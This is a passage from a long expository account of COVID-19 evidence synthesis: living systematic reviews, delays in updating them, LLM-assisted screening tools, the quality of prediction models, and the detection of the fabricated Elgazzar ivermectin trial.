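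Even with this help, the team missed its target of an update every three months. The fourth version appeared 362 days after its search, and the fifth appeared 324 days after its own. When a journal published the fifth version in May 2022, the omicron variant had already spread widely, but the review covered only studies published by July 2021. In that version, which has the same title as the 2020 article, Buitrago-Garcia, Ipekci and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that there were more new publications than their reviewers could handle.

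Much of the work went into papers that turned out to be irrelevant. The five searches produced 8,238 records, and the final version included 146 studies across all its questions (fewer than one in fifty). Databases have no label for studies that happen to record whether infected people had symptoms, so the Bern team had to search with broad terms.

The team also reduced the work by narrowing the review. It issued seven versions of its protocol between April 2020 and July 2022. At first, when there were few publications, it accepted studies from any setting. After the third version of the review, it excluded investigations of single families, studies restricted to people already diagnosed, and studies that did not report how many people had been tested. These rules removed 67 articles that earlier versions had included. Heron and colleagues point out that a team can narrow its scope without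 changing its original search, but would have to search again to widen it.

The exclusions removed some of the most biased evidence but made the versions harder to compare. Readers can't tell from the headline figures how much of the change in results between the third and fourth versions came from new studies and how much from new rules.

The latest version was also needlessly hard to find. medRxiv lets authors add new versions to the same record until a journal publishes the review. After that, they can post only a major update, which gets a new identifier. PLOS Medicine, which published the Bern review, also gives major updates new identifiers. The five versions are therefore spread over two preprint records and two journal articles. The BMJ instead keeps the same identifier for all versions of a living review and adds a note to show readers which update they have.

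### Why the team stopped giving a single figure

By early 2021 the studies disagreed so much that an average meant little. The team showed this with a prediction interval, which is the range in which the result of a new study in a similar setting would be likely to fall. A confidence interval, by contrast, describes only the uncertainty about the average. In a simple form, the prediction interval is:

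average ± t × √(variance between studies + standard error of the average²)

The multiplier t is close to 2 when there are many studies. The fifth version can serve as an example. Its overall average, which the team used as a reference point for comparing subgroups, was 32%, with a confidence interval from 27% to 38%. Calculations with proportions usually use log odds, which keep the limits between 0% and 100%. On that scale, the average is −0.75, its standard error is about 0.13, and the variance between studies is 2.19. The prediction interval is therefore −0.75 ± 1.98 × √(2.19 + 0.02), or from −3.69 to 2.18, which converts back to 2% to 90%.

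Nearly all of that width comes from the variance between studies. More studies would reduce the standard error, but it is already so small that the interval would hardly change.

The prediction interval widened with almost every version:

| Date of search | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | 23–37% |
| April 2020 | 3–55% |
| June 2020 | 3–67% |
| February 2021 | 2–89% |
| July 2021 | 2–90% |

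The first interval is the same as that version's confidence interval because the team detected almost no variation between the eight studies. That was weak evidence that the studies agreed. The six family investigations included only 39 people in total, too few to reveal anything but very large differences, so the small amount of data made the first estimate look precise.

Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues had expected the later studies to agree better. They hoped in particular that studies which screened a whole group of people and followed up those infected would be less biased. In fact these screening studies produced much higher figures than investigations that started from a known case or outbreak:

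| How investigators found the infections | Average proportion asymptomatic (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Tracing the contacts of a known case | 16% (8–29%) |
| Investigating an outbreak | 20% (14–28%) |
| Screening in the community | 39% (26–53%) |
| Screening in institutions such as nursing homes | 45% (35–56%) |
| Screening at workplaces such as hospitals | 41% (26–59%) |

One likely reason is that outbreak investigators question people more closely about symptoms. The average asymptomatic share was 29% in screening studies with a low risk of bias in assessing symptoms, compared with 47% in the rest. The list of recognised symptoms also grew during the pandemic to include loss of smell and taste, so a study that asked only about cough and fever would count some ill people as symptom-free. Other studies probably underestimated the share, because people with symptoms were more likely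 to get tested.

These differences explained only a small part of the variation. Study design and setting accounted for 16% of the variance between studies, world region for 9% and date of publication for 4%. Age may matter, since children seem more likely than adults to have no symptoms, but only 22 of the 130 studies gave the average age of their participants. Vaccination and new variants also changed what investigators were measuring. Two early studies of omicron reported that 57% of 291 infected people in India and 1 of 81 in Norway had no symptoms. The people in both studies were highly vaccinated, but only the Norwegian investigators reported following them up.

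In the fifth version, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues reported the prediction interval and the range of the middle half of the study results, 14% to 50%, rather than an overall average as their answer. They gave an average only for contact and outbreak investigations, where it was 19% with a prediction interval still as wide as 2% to 70%. They still concluded that most infections were not persistently asymptomatic. This conclusion is well supported for contact and outbreak investigations but less secure for screening studies, a quarter of which gave figures above 65%.

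Other reviewers kept publishing single averages, which ranged from 17% to 41%, often with narrow confidence intervals. The Bern team recalculated three of the largest of these reviews and got prediction intervals of 1–83%, 4–97% and 3–89%. A policymaker who compared only the averages might have thought the reviewers disagreed about the virus, when each had averaged a different mix of very inconsistent studies.

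Updating gave a clearer answer to a related question, how often people without symptoms infected their close contacts compared with people who had symptoms. In the fourth version, the risk for contacts of asymptomatic people was 0.43 times the risk for contacts of people with symptoms, but the confidence interval, from 0.05 to 3.44, was too wide for the result to be of much use. After five more months of publications, the estimate was 0.32, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.64. These studies measured both groups in the same place with the same methods, so many of the differences between studies cancelled out. The living review worked well here because the new studies could answer the question, whereas most of the new studies used to estimate the proportion of asymptomatic infections had been designed for some other purpose.

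### How typical the missed updates were

The Bern team updated its review more often than most. In November 2022, Heron and colleagues searched a WHO database for COVID-19 reviews with "living systematic review" in the title and found 97. They reported that authors had updated 34 of these (35%) at least once. Their own breakdown by date adds up to 40 (41%), and the paper does not explain the difference:

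| Review first published | Reviews | Updated at least once |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2020 | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| July–December 2020 | 28 | 15 (54%) |
| January–June 2021 | 22 | 7 (32%) |
| July–December 2021 | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| January–June 2022 | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| July–November 2022 | 5 | 2 (40%) |

Tiguman, Silva and Galvão reported a higher figure in *Comparison of Updates to Living Systematic Reviews Related to COVID-19*. Of the 52 living reviews they found on any subject published by the end of 2020, 31 (60%) had been updated by the end of 2021. COVID-19 reviews took nine months on average to get a first update, while the others took 30 months. After adjustment for the journal's prominence and whether the article was free to read, COVID-19 reviews were about 3.6 times as likely as other living reviews to get their first update in any given month (interval 1.4 to 9.6).

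Most of the gap between 35% and 60% comes from which reviews the researchers counted. Tiguman and colleagues included no reviews published after 2020 and gave every team at least a year to update. Heron and colleagues included reviews that were only weeks or months old. Of the reviews in Heron and colleagues' table that were first published in 2020, 22 of 37 (59%) had an update. The match with 60% is partly luck, since nearly half of Tiguman and colleagues' reviews were about other subjects, but it suggests that teams in the two samples updated their reviews at fairly similar rates.

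Teams that first published in early 2021 had at least 16 months to update their reviews, but only about a third did, so lack of time cannot fully explain the missing updates. Researchers who started later seem to have been less able or less willing to continue.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Living Systematic Review for COVID-19*, examined 64 reviews and classed 77% as never updated, a bleaker figure than Heron and colleagues gave. This is probably partly because they searched databases of journal articles, while Heron and colleagues also counted updates posted as preprints or on a review's own website.

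Even Cochrane, which had tested living reviews before the pandemic and written guidance on them, struggled to keep its own current. In *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) found 25 such reviews in June 2023. Thirteen had no updates, eight had one, and only four had more than one. Six teams had promised an update every four to six months, but only one kept to its schedule.

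De Silva and colleagues also estimated how much evidence was missing from reviews. They compared 16 reviews of treatment and prevention with a list of trials kept for Australia's living guideline. Of 241 trials that seemed to fit the reviews' criteria, the reviews accounted for 118 and listed four as awaiting assessment. The other 119, with more than 36,000 participants, did not appear in the reviews.

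It is unclear how many conclusions those trials would have changed. The review authors De Silva and colleagues interviewed believed their conclusions still held, but had not checked them against the missing trials. Among the 12 updated reviews, authors reported that conclusions changed in six and stayed the same in two, and did not say for the other four. Teams may have been quicker to update when they expected a change, so the same proportion may not apply to the reviews that were not updated, but it is still a good reason not to assume that their conclusions hold.

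The interviewees, several of whom had clinical duties, said the work became harder to sustain as funding ended and normal jobs resumed. Slow editing added to the delays. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. Only six authors agreed to be interviewed, but together they had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews.

### What readers could not find out

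A living review that has not changed for a year may have been abandoned, or it may be current because its authors have kept searching and found nothing important. Readers often could not tell which. Among the 64 reviews that Chen and colleagues examined, 41% did not state how often the authors searched, 80% did not state how often they screened the results, and 20% did not state how often they would update the review. Of the 20 Cochrane reviews still officially living in June 2023, only one gave readers access to studies identified after its publication.

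Authors had no standard list of what to report about the living process until November 2024, when PRISMA, the main reporting guideline for systematic reviews, gained an extension for living reviews. A shared list should make omissions easier to spot, but it doesn't ensure that teams carry out the searches they promised.

Several teams often did the same work. Heron and colleagues found four living reviews of the accuracy of rapid antigen tests, four of the effectiveness of vaccines and three of long-term symptoms. Chen and colleagues found three of the antiviral remdesivir and three of cell therapy. They suggested that some of this duplication happened because authors had not registered their plans, as was true of about a fifth of the reviews. This is plausible but incomplete, because registration only helps if other teams check the register and are willing to give up their own projects.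 A fourth review of the same tests probably adds less than two experienced reviewers could have added by joining a team like the one in Bern.

### Deciding when to stop

Stopping is reasonable when an update would no longer help anyone, but few teams planned for it. Chen and colleagues found that only 34% of reviews stated when or why they would stop. Teams that set a period chose one to two years, and others said they would stop when new evidence was unlikely to emerge. Heron and colleagues found no review with a clear announcement that it had ended.

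One Cochrane author told De Silva and colleagues that the team's review needed no more updates but the website had no way to show this, so "nobody knows what we are thinking". A dated line at the top of the review, stating that the team had stopped searching and why, would have solved this with almost no effort.

The Bern team had planned to stop when the estimates were stable and unlikely to change, or when the question no longer mattered. Neither condition had been met when the team stopped giving an average, because the question still mattered and the study results had become less consistent. In the last two versions, the team concluded that further updates with the same types of study were unlikely to produce a reliable figure. This suggests a third condition that other teams could adopt in advance, which is to stop when the studies being published cannot answer the question. Better studies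 are needed at that point, and the Bern team called for investigators to follow people from before infection and ask about symptoms in a consistent way. However, funding for the existing studies of this kind was not secure.

### Automated screening and extraction

Reviewers had some software during the pandemic, mostly for finding and sorting papers. Chen and colleagues found that 12 of the 64 teams used automation, seven of them for searching. Some teams trained a program on their own earlier decisions and used it to discard records very unlikely to be relevant. Such programs tended to work better for randomised trials than for observational studies. Few of the data extraction tools were publicly available, and none of the living reviews Heron and colleagues discussed in detail mentioned using one.

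Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now attempt both tasks without special training for each review. The preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) describes otto-SR, a system that covers the process from the first search to the analysis. According to the University of British Columbia's wiki, otto-SR uses two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 to screen papers and o3-mini to extract data.

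Cao and colleagues compared the system's screening with that of the usual two human reviewers. They reported sensitivity, the share of relevant papers kept, and specificity, the share of irrelevant papers discarded.

| Measure | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy of data extraction | 93.1% | 79.7% |

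If a search like the Bern team's last one returned 3,000 records, 60 of them relevant, then at these screening rates otto-SR would miss two relevant papers and the human reviewers would miss 11. Each would also keep about 60 irrelevant papers, which someone would have to remove later. According to otto-SR's website, the system processed 146,000 records and completed 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that would take one person about 12 years.

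These are the developers' own results. Cao's later conference abstract describes the human comparators as "graduate-level", so experienced review teams might have done better. The models may also have seen some of the published reviews during training, which would make those reviews an easier test than a new question. In a revised abstract, the developers added a test of risk-of-bias assessment, which requires more judgement than copying numbers from a table. The UBC Wiki lists the system as unreleased in 2026, so outside researchers cannot simply run it on their own reviews.

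Other groups have tested other systems, with mixed results. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six language models on 23 Cochrane reviews. In a first test on 800 records, the best model found every relevant paper, while the best human found 77.5%. The highest precision, meaning the share of kept papers that were relevant, was 92.7%. That figure depends heavily on the test set, which was balanced between relevant and irrelevant records. A model that found every relevant paper with 92.7% precision on this set would have a precision of about 21% in a search where only 2% of records were relevant, if its error rate stayed the same. The researchers then tested the best combinations of models and instructions on 119,695 records from realistic searches.

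Extraction has been the weaker part. An open-source system built on OpenAI's o3 model reached about 75% accuracy on reviews published after the ones used to develop it, far below otto-SR's accuracy. A system based on GPT-4o reached 96% for text after its developers adjusted their method, but they judged that it could not yet replace people for extracting numbers. Meta-analysts need numbers most, and a single misplaced figure from a large trial can change a pooled result.

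To develop these methods, Cochrane launched an AI Methods Group in 2024 with the Campbell Collaboration, the Joanna Briggs Institute and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Between them, these three partners support reviews in social policy, health care and environmental management.

Faster screening would have helped the Bern team get through its 4,213 records, but not resolve the inconsistent studies among them. It would also have left part of Cochrane's problem unsolved. Of the 119 trials missing from Cochrane's living reviews, 69 came out after the latest version of the relevant review, and quicker searching and screening might have added them. Nearly all of the other 50 came out between the review's submission and its publication.

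## Prediction models: a living review that found most of its field unreliable

In early 2020, hospitals wanted to know which patients had COVID-19 and which would become seriously ill. Many researchers offered prediction models, which are formulas or computer programs that estimate risk from facts about a patient, such as age, blood results or a chest scan. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that someone has the disease, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event such as death. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) covered both kinds in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a living review for the BMJ. They took most of their records from the COVID-19 database that the Bern team also used.

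Wynants and her colleagues rated each model separately, rather than combining many studies into one estimate as the reviews on drugs and asymptomatic infection did. They posted the ratings on a public website so that doctors could see which models to trust.

| Version | Last search | Studies | Models | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 March 2020 | 27 | 31 | All high or unclear |
| Update 1 | 7 April 2020 | 51 | 66 | All high or unclear |
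| Update 2 | 5 May 2020 | 107 | 145 | All high or unclear |
| Update 3 | 1 July 2020 | 169 | 232 | 226 high (97%), 6 unclear |
| Update 4 | 17 February 2021 | 412 | 731 | Of 606 prognostic models: 545 high (90%), 32 unclear, 29 low |

The counts include both new models and tests of existing ones. In update 4 the team appraised only prognostic models, because the wide availability of COVID-19 tests had made diagnostic models less useful.

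The first version came out two weeks after its last search. Later versions took much longer, and the BMJ accepted the final one 17 months after its last search. From update 3 onwards, the team added only peer-reviewed articles, not new preprints. This delayed the review's warnings about new models, but it also provided an informal test of peer review. Update 3 added 87 models from journal articles, and Wynants and colleagues rated none of them at low risk of bias.

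### How the reviewers judged a model

The team used PROBAST, the prediction model risk of bias assessment tool. It has 20 questions in four domains, and two reviewers answered them independently for each model. According to *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest*, a review that used the same tool, one answer of "no" or "probably no" puts a domain at high risk, and one high-risk domain puts the whole model at high risk.

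The two questions in the participants domain cover where the data came from and whom the researchers included. A diagnostic model should be tested on people whose doctors suspect COVID-19, because it is meant for them. In update 3, Wynants and colleagues found unrepresentative comparison patients in 24% of the non-imaging diagnostic models. Some developers of prognostic models left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. This excludes people who neither recovered nor died quickly, whose outcomes are probably the hardest to predict.

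In the predictors domain (three questions), reviewers check that researchers measured each predictor the same way for everyone and without knowing the outcome, and that doctors would have the information when they needed the prediction. Two of the ten models for grading severity used predictors assessed by someone who already knew how ill the patient was.

The outcome domain (six questions) covers how researchers defined and determined the event being predicted. Two of the severity models used a predictor, such as fever, that was also part of the definition of severe disease, so the prediction was partly circular. Three other models were meant to predict hospital admission for COVID-19 but used only records of patients with other respiratory illnesses.

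The analysis domain (nine questions) covers sample size, missing data and how researchers measured performance. The usual measure is the C index. For a model that predicts death, this is how often the model gives a higher risk to the patient who died, across all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. A C index of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The C index doesn't measure calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the event. A model that predicted twice each patient's true risk could still rank patients perfectly, but a doctor who used it to admit everyone above 20% would admit too many.

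| Domain | High risk in update 3 (232 models) | High risk in update 4 (606 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 42% | 18% |
| Predictors | 6% | 4% |
| Outcome | 22% | 17% |
| Analysis | 94% | 87% |

Update 4 left out the diagnostic models, many of which had unsuitable comparison patients, so the fall in the participants row is not good evidence of improvement.

The tool failed 97% of models, and a single bad answer can be enough for a high risk rating. That rating means that a model's reported accuracy is probably too high, not that the model is worthless. But the common faults in update 4 were serious. Wynants and colleagues found that 67% of the models had too few patients, 56% had an incomplete or inappropriate evaluation of performance, and 48% handled missing data badly. A quarter of the models were at low risk in every domain except analysis, so their developers had collected adequate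 data and could have avoided the problem with better statistics.

### How flaws inflate accuracy

Gozes and colleagues developed an early model to diagnose COVID-19 from CT scans, using 50 patients. They tested it on Chinese patients with the disease and American patients without it, and reported a C index of 0.996. With this design, a model can score highly by detecting any difference between the two countries' scans, such as the type of scanner, even if it can't detect the disease. Wynants and colleagues rated the model at high risk of bias.

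The published results do not show how much of the 0.996 came from such differences, but an experiment by Maguolo and colleagues on chest X-rays suggests it could be a lot. They removed the lungs from the images and trained a program on what was left. It could still identify which collection an image came from, with scores between 0.92 and 0.9997 on a measure equivalent to the C index. So if all the COVID-19 images come from one collection and all the others from another, a program can appear almost perfect without using the lungs.

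Overfitting can also inflate a model's reported performance. A model with many predictors and few patients will fit chance patterns in its data that do not recur in new patients. One rule of thumb is to have at least ten patients with the outcome for every predictor considered. Feng and colleagues used 18 predictors to diagnose COVID-19 pneumonia, but only 26 of their 132 patients had it, about 1.4 per predictor. They reported a C index of 0.94 after testing the model on only 32 later patients. Yu and colleagues reported that their model perfectly identified severe disease in children, but they had only eight severe cases and tested the model on the same children they used to develop it.

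The effect is easier to see when other researchers test a model. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records* says that Colombi and colleagues studied 236 patients and reported a score of 0.83 without CT results and 0.86 with them. In an independent test on 411 patients at one British centre, Colombi's model scored 0.69 (confidence interval 0.63 to 0.74). Overfitting probably explains some of the drop, though differences between the patients or in how the outcome was defined may also have contributed.

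### Chest images and hidden duplicates

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) covers models that used chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts and colleagues found 319 relevant papers from January to October 2020, but 258 did not describe their methods or data well enough for a full review. They judged none of the models in the other 61 to be of potential clinical use. The version published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2021 covers 62 papers and reaches the same conclusion.

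The reviewers excluded 258 papers for poor documentation, which does not show that the models were inaccurate. Some of these papers had appeared in leading journals, and the reviewers did not count details available only in a paper's online code. The conclusion about clinical use is better supported for the 61 papers they examined closely. Using PROBAST, they rated 54 at high risk of bias and the other seven at unclear risk.

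Sixteen of the 61 papers used the same collection of pneumonia X-rays for comparison. Those X-rays came from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults, and the papers commonly failed to mention the children's ages. A program could separate the two groups by recognising a child's chest, which would be useless in a clinic where all the patients were adults.

Combined datasets caused a less obvious problem. Many public collections accepted COVID-19 images from anyone, and people merged these collections and released them under new names. Roberts and colleagues called the results "Frankenstein datasets". The creators of one didn't realise that one of the collections they had combined already contained another. Developers normally train a program on some images and test it on others, but with such a dataset they could unknowingly use the same image for both.

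Suppose a program classifies 70% of new images correctly and 100% of the images it was trained on. If half the test images are copies from the training set, its measured accuracy will be 85%. A larger test set will not correct this if it contains the same proportion of copies.

External validation, testing a model on data from a different source, should reveal this problem. Only 13 of the 61 papers reported it, and one of those tests was invalid because the "external" dataset included both datasets used for training. Developers can reduce the risk by tracing each image to its origin, keeping each patient's images from appearing in both the training and test sets, and testing on images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

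Even careful teams can collectively overfit if they all compete for the best score on one public dataset. Some methods will score well by chance, and researchers are most likely to publish and copy those methods.

### The models that held up

In update 3, Wynants and colleagues named two promising models but rated both as unclear. The Jehi model, based on data from 11,672 people, estimated the chance of having COVID-19. The 4C Mortality Score, based on data from 35,463 British hospital patients, estimated the chance of dying in hospital. COVID-PRECISE's *Living Review*, the review group's website, still lists both as unclear.

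The final version instead recommended eight prognostic models that had performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias:

| Model | What it predicts | C index on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| QCovid (four models) | Hospital admission or death in the general population | 0.85–0.93 |
| PRIEST | Death or organ support within 30 days, for emergency patients | 0.80 |
| Carr | Intensive care or death within 14 days, for hospital patients | 0.79 |
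| ISARIC4C Deterioration | Breathing support, critical care or death, for hospital patients | 0.77 |
| Xie | Death in hospital | 0.76 |

QCovid's higher scores do not make it the best choice in a hospital. Risks are easier to rank in the general population, which includes both healthy young adults and frail older people, than among patients who are all ill enough to be admitted.

Most of these models came from unusually large studies. QCovid's developers had records for about six million people, compared with a median of 414 across all the new prognostic models.

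The result for Xie's model comes from the same 411-patient British study that tested Colombi's. The study compared 22 models and scores on the same patients, with C indexes ranging from 0.56 to 0.78. The highest was below 0.81, the median reported across the models for COVID-19 patients. The study covered only one centre, but its results are what one would expect if many of the reported figures were too optimistic.

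The new models also had little advantage over older scores. In the British study, Xie's model and REMS, an emergency score that predates the pandemic, both reached 0.76 for deaths in hospital. An early version of Carr's model and NEWS2, an existing early-warning score, both reached 0.78 for deterioration, but the results are not directly comparable because Carr's was for deterioration within 14 days and NEWS2's was for deterioration within one day.

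A model that performed well in one place could still give inaccurate risk estimates elsewhere. QCovid underestimated risk for high-risk people in its external test until its developers recalibrated it, and the calibration of the Carr and ISARIC4C models varied between settings. Vaccination, new variants and changes in treatment could also make any of these models less accurate. Wynants and colleagues therefore advised testing the models further, and updating them if necessary, before use.

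### Whether the warnings changed anything

Within weeks of the first models appearing, Wynants and colleagues advised against using any of them. Developers who published later could have learned from the criticism, but there is only weak evidence that they did.

The final version contained 29 low-risk ratings, after none in the first four versions, but they came from only five of the 310 prognostic studies. The single British study accounted for 22 of them and the QCovid study for four. Of the 381 newly developed models, seven (2%) were at low risk of bias.

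Some practices improved. Among prognostic models, the share with a calibration plot, a graph that compares predicted with observed risks, rose from about 13% in update 3 to 26% in update 4. Independent tests of existing models rose from at most 21% of the prognostic total to 37%. Wynants and colleagues had asked for both, but researchers might have done more testing anyway once there were more models to test. Without a comparison group, the review's effect can't be separated from changes that would have happened over time anyway.

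Some researchers clearly knew about the warnings. The paper that reported Colombi's original results also described the review's harsh verdict on 50 prognostic models, yet it developed another mortality model. *Regional performance variation in external validation of four prediction models* was a more useful response. It used the first version of the review to help choose existing models to test, and found that their performance varied by region. The review team also began collecting patient records from several countries so that it could test models itself.

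Developers repeated flaws that reviewers had already described. Wynants and colleagues listed unsuitable comparison patients among the main faults in spring 2020, but Roberts and colleagues were still finding new papers with this flaw when they searched that October. A review's criticism can help developers avoid such a flaw only if they read it before they choose their data. Journal referees could have enforced the advice later, but many approved the flawed papers.

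Nobody knows how often hospitals used the poorly rated models. Doctors could directly use about 160 of the 381 new prognostic models, including 35 that were web calculators. Wynants and colleagues warned against routine use without further testing, but they could not withdraw a calculator or make its owner display their rating. The Jehi model's online calculator did not fully match the formula its developers had published, and a doctor who went straight to the calculator could easily have missed the reviewers' warning about the mismatch.

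Wynants and colleagues found that clinicians had used some models with no scientific publication, though they did not report how many. They also found calculators that were put online while the papers describing them were still under review and unavailable even on request. A review of published studies could not assess either kind. The team recommended that clinical guidelines endorse only algorithms that are public and open to checking, which would give developers a reason to publish their models and have them tested.

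## Ivermectin: suspect trials in the meta-analyses

Wynants and her colleagues could find most of the faults in prediction models by reading the papers closely, but invented patients are much harder to spot that way. In 2021, several teams of reviewers reported that ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug, greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. One of the largest trials they relied on came with a file of patient records that showed strong signs of fabrication, and nobody reported these signs for more than six months.

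Interest in ivermectin began with a laboratory finding that it stopped the coronavirus from multiplying in cells. The concentrations needed were higher than approved doses produce in the body, which was a reason to doubt any large benefit. But in early 2021 doctors had no readily available treatment for patients at home, and ivermectin was cheap and familiar.

### Eight months from preprint to withdrawal

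| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2020 | Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and five colleagues post a preprint on the server Research Square |
| 28 December 2020 | They post a third draft with a link to a file of patient records |
| Early 2021 | Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool presents a meta-analysis showing 83% fewer deaths |
| June 2021 | Andrew Bryant, Theresa Lawrie and colleagues publish a meta-analysis showing 62% fewer deaths |
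| 6 July 2021 | Hill's team publishes its meta-analysis, now showing 56% fewer deaths |
| 14 July 2021 | Research Square withdraws the Elgazzar preprint |
| 28 July 2021 | Cochrane publishes the first version of its review |
| August 2021 | A journal issues an expression of concern about Hill's paper |
| February 2022 | Hill's team publishes a new analysis that sorts the trials by quality |
| June 2022 | Cochrane updates its review after checking the trials' integrity |

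Elgazzar and his colleagues described a trial with 600 participants: 400 patients and 200 people at risk of infection. They reported two deaths among the 200 patients who received ivermectin and 24 among the 200 who did not, a reduction of more than 90%.

Bryant and colleagues searched for trials up to 25 April 2021 and found 15 that reported deaths, with 2,438 patients in total. Their pooled risk ratio was 0.38 (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.73), and they rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate. According to The Hospitalist's *Ivermectin–COVID-19 study retracted; authors blame file mix-up*, people tweeted the article more than 45,000 times.

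The team had followed many of the usual procedures. Two people searched the databases independently, and the team contacted investigators for missing information. Elgazzar's group was among those that replied with data. The team also used trial sequential analysis, which holds early results to a stricter test. But to calculate how many patients were needed, it assumed that ivermectin reduced deaths by as much as its own meta-analysis had just found. If bad trials had inflated that effect, the calculated number would be too low and the result would pass the test too easily.

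The journal editor who handled Hill's paper recalled in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) that the researchers behind the largest trial had repeatedly assured Hill their data were sound.

Reviewers disagreed about ivermectin before anyone suspected fraud. i-Base (2021), an HIV treatment information service, reported that Roman and colleagues pooled ten trials and got a risk ratio for death of 0.37, almost the same as Bryant's, but with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 1.13. They concluded that ivermectin was not a viable treatment. Their estimate amounts to 63% fewer deaths, but an interval that wide makes it poor evidence for or against the drug. The two teams' opposite conclusions came more from the difference in statistical significance than from any difference in the average result.

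### What Lawrence and the other checkers found

Jack Lawrence, a medical student, examined the Elgazzar preprint and asked others to help. Nick Brown, who specialises in detecting scientific fraud, analysed the file of patient records. Kyle Sheldrick, a doctor in Sydney, was already examining the preprint independently. Lawrence published the findings on Grftr News in *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*.

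| Check | Finding | Material needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the text with earlier publications | Nearly all of the introduction was copied | Paper |
| Compare standard deviations with ranges | Several were mathematically impossible | Paper |
| Compare the registration date with the trial dates | The authors registered the trial after finishing it | Paper and trial registry |
| Compare deaths in the paper and the file | Numbers differed in three of four patient groups | Patient records |
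| Look for repeated patients | Records of about 79 people were nearly identical to others | Patient records |
| Compare deaths with the official start date | Almost half of the deaths came before it | Patient records |
| Count the final digits of measurements | Almost no results for one blood test ended in 3 | Patient records |

The copied text was the easiest problem to recognise because someone had replaced words with synonyms. "Severe acute respiratory syndrome", part of the virus's name, had become "extreme intense respiratory syndrome". The copied introduction was a good reason to look further, although it did not prove that the results were false.

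The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, and it can't be much more than half the difference between the lowest and highest values. If a trial's patients are aged 20 to 60, for example, a standard deviation of 30 years must be a mistake. Anyone with the published table could have checked this.

The patient records contained much stronger evidence. Four men had the initials NME, NEM, NES and NES. All were 51, had diarrhoea and the same haemoglobin level, were diagnosed on 22 May and died on 29 May. At least ten more of the recorded deaths appeared to be duplicates, bringing duplicates to about half of the total. Some copies differed in one or two values, which makes a copy-and-paste error less likely. A misspelling of "cough" also recurred across patients.

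The four men also died ten days before 8 June 2020, when the authors said they received ethical approval and began the trial. The paper reported four deaths among patients with milder disease who received standard treatment, but the file recorded none. For severely ill patients on ivermectin, the paper reported two deaths and the file recorded four.

The final digits of precise measurements should usually be spread fairly evenly. Only two or three of at least 250 results for ferritin, a protein that stores iron, ended in 3. If every digit were equally likely, about 25 would be expected, and the chance of three or fewer would be about 1 in 70 million. Sheldrick calculated an even lower chance and said that no laboratory machine would produce such a pattern.

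Lawrence reported his concerns to Research Square, which withdrew the preprint a day later. It gave only "ethical concerns" as the reason, and the earlier versions stayed online. Elgazzar said that nobody had given him a chance to defend the work first, according to Nature's *Flawed ivermectin preprint highlights challenges of COVID drug studies* (2021). Grftr News had asked the authors for comment and received no reply. Lawrence acknowledged that the file might be a practice dataset posted by mistake, though this would not explain the impossible figures in the paper. He also corrected his criticism about patients younger than the stated minimum age after learning that earlier drafts had given the right age range.

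The preprint had been public for 243 days, and the link to the records for 198. The file's password was "1234", according to *Ivermectin*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Brown completed an extensive first analysis within hours of receiving the data.

### Why careful reviewers missed it

Having two people independently copy numbers from a paper catches typing errors, but it doesn't detect false numbers in the paper itself. Risk-of-bias ratings are no better at this because they rely on the investigators' own account of the trial, and a fabricated trial can have a perfect description and no missing data.

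Meta-analysts also had no routine reason to open the file, because they needed only the number of patients and deaths in each group, which the paper gave. Before Lawrence's investigation, a January 2021 briefing from South Africa's health department had rated the study at high risk of bias because it left out so much detail, and the epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz had criticised its contradictions. Neither had shown that the data were unreliable.

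Access to individual patient records seems to help journal editors detect false data. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal Anaesthesia between 2017 and 2020, and published the results as *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2021). He judged that 44% of trials contained false data when he had the individual records (67 of 153), compared with 2% when he had only the summary figures (6 of 373). Editors sometimes requested records because they already had doubts, so the trials with records were probably worse on average, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

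Like Elgazzar's trial, a published Lebanese trial by Raad and colleagues appeared to contain duplicated patients. It had reported that ivermectin reduced hospital admissions. Its authors retracted the paper after admitting that the data were garbled, which they blamed on a mix-up of files. A group including Lawrence, Brown, Sheldrick and Meyerowitz-Katz then checked other ivermectin trials. Respectful Insolence's *Ivermectin is the new hydroxychloroquine take 7* (2021), a post on a medical blog, quoted the BBC's report that the group had found serious errors or signs of potential fraud in more than a third of 26 major trials. Serious errors can be honest mistakes, so this figure is not an estimate of how common fraud was.

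### How one or two trials moved the result

Hill's team published four main estimates in about a year:

| Version | Trials used | Risk ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation, early 2021 | Early trials | 0.17 (0.08–0.35) |
| Journal article, July 2021 | All eligible trials | 0.44 (0.25–0.77) |
| First revision, 2021 | Without Elgazzar, Raad and trials at high risk of bias | 0.90 (0.57–1.42) |
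| New article, February 2022 | Trials at low risk of bias | 0.96 (0.56–1.66) |

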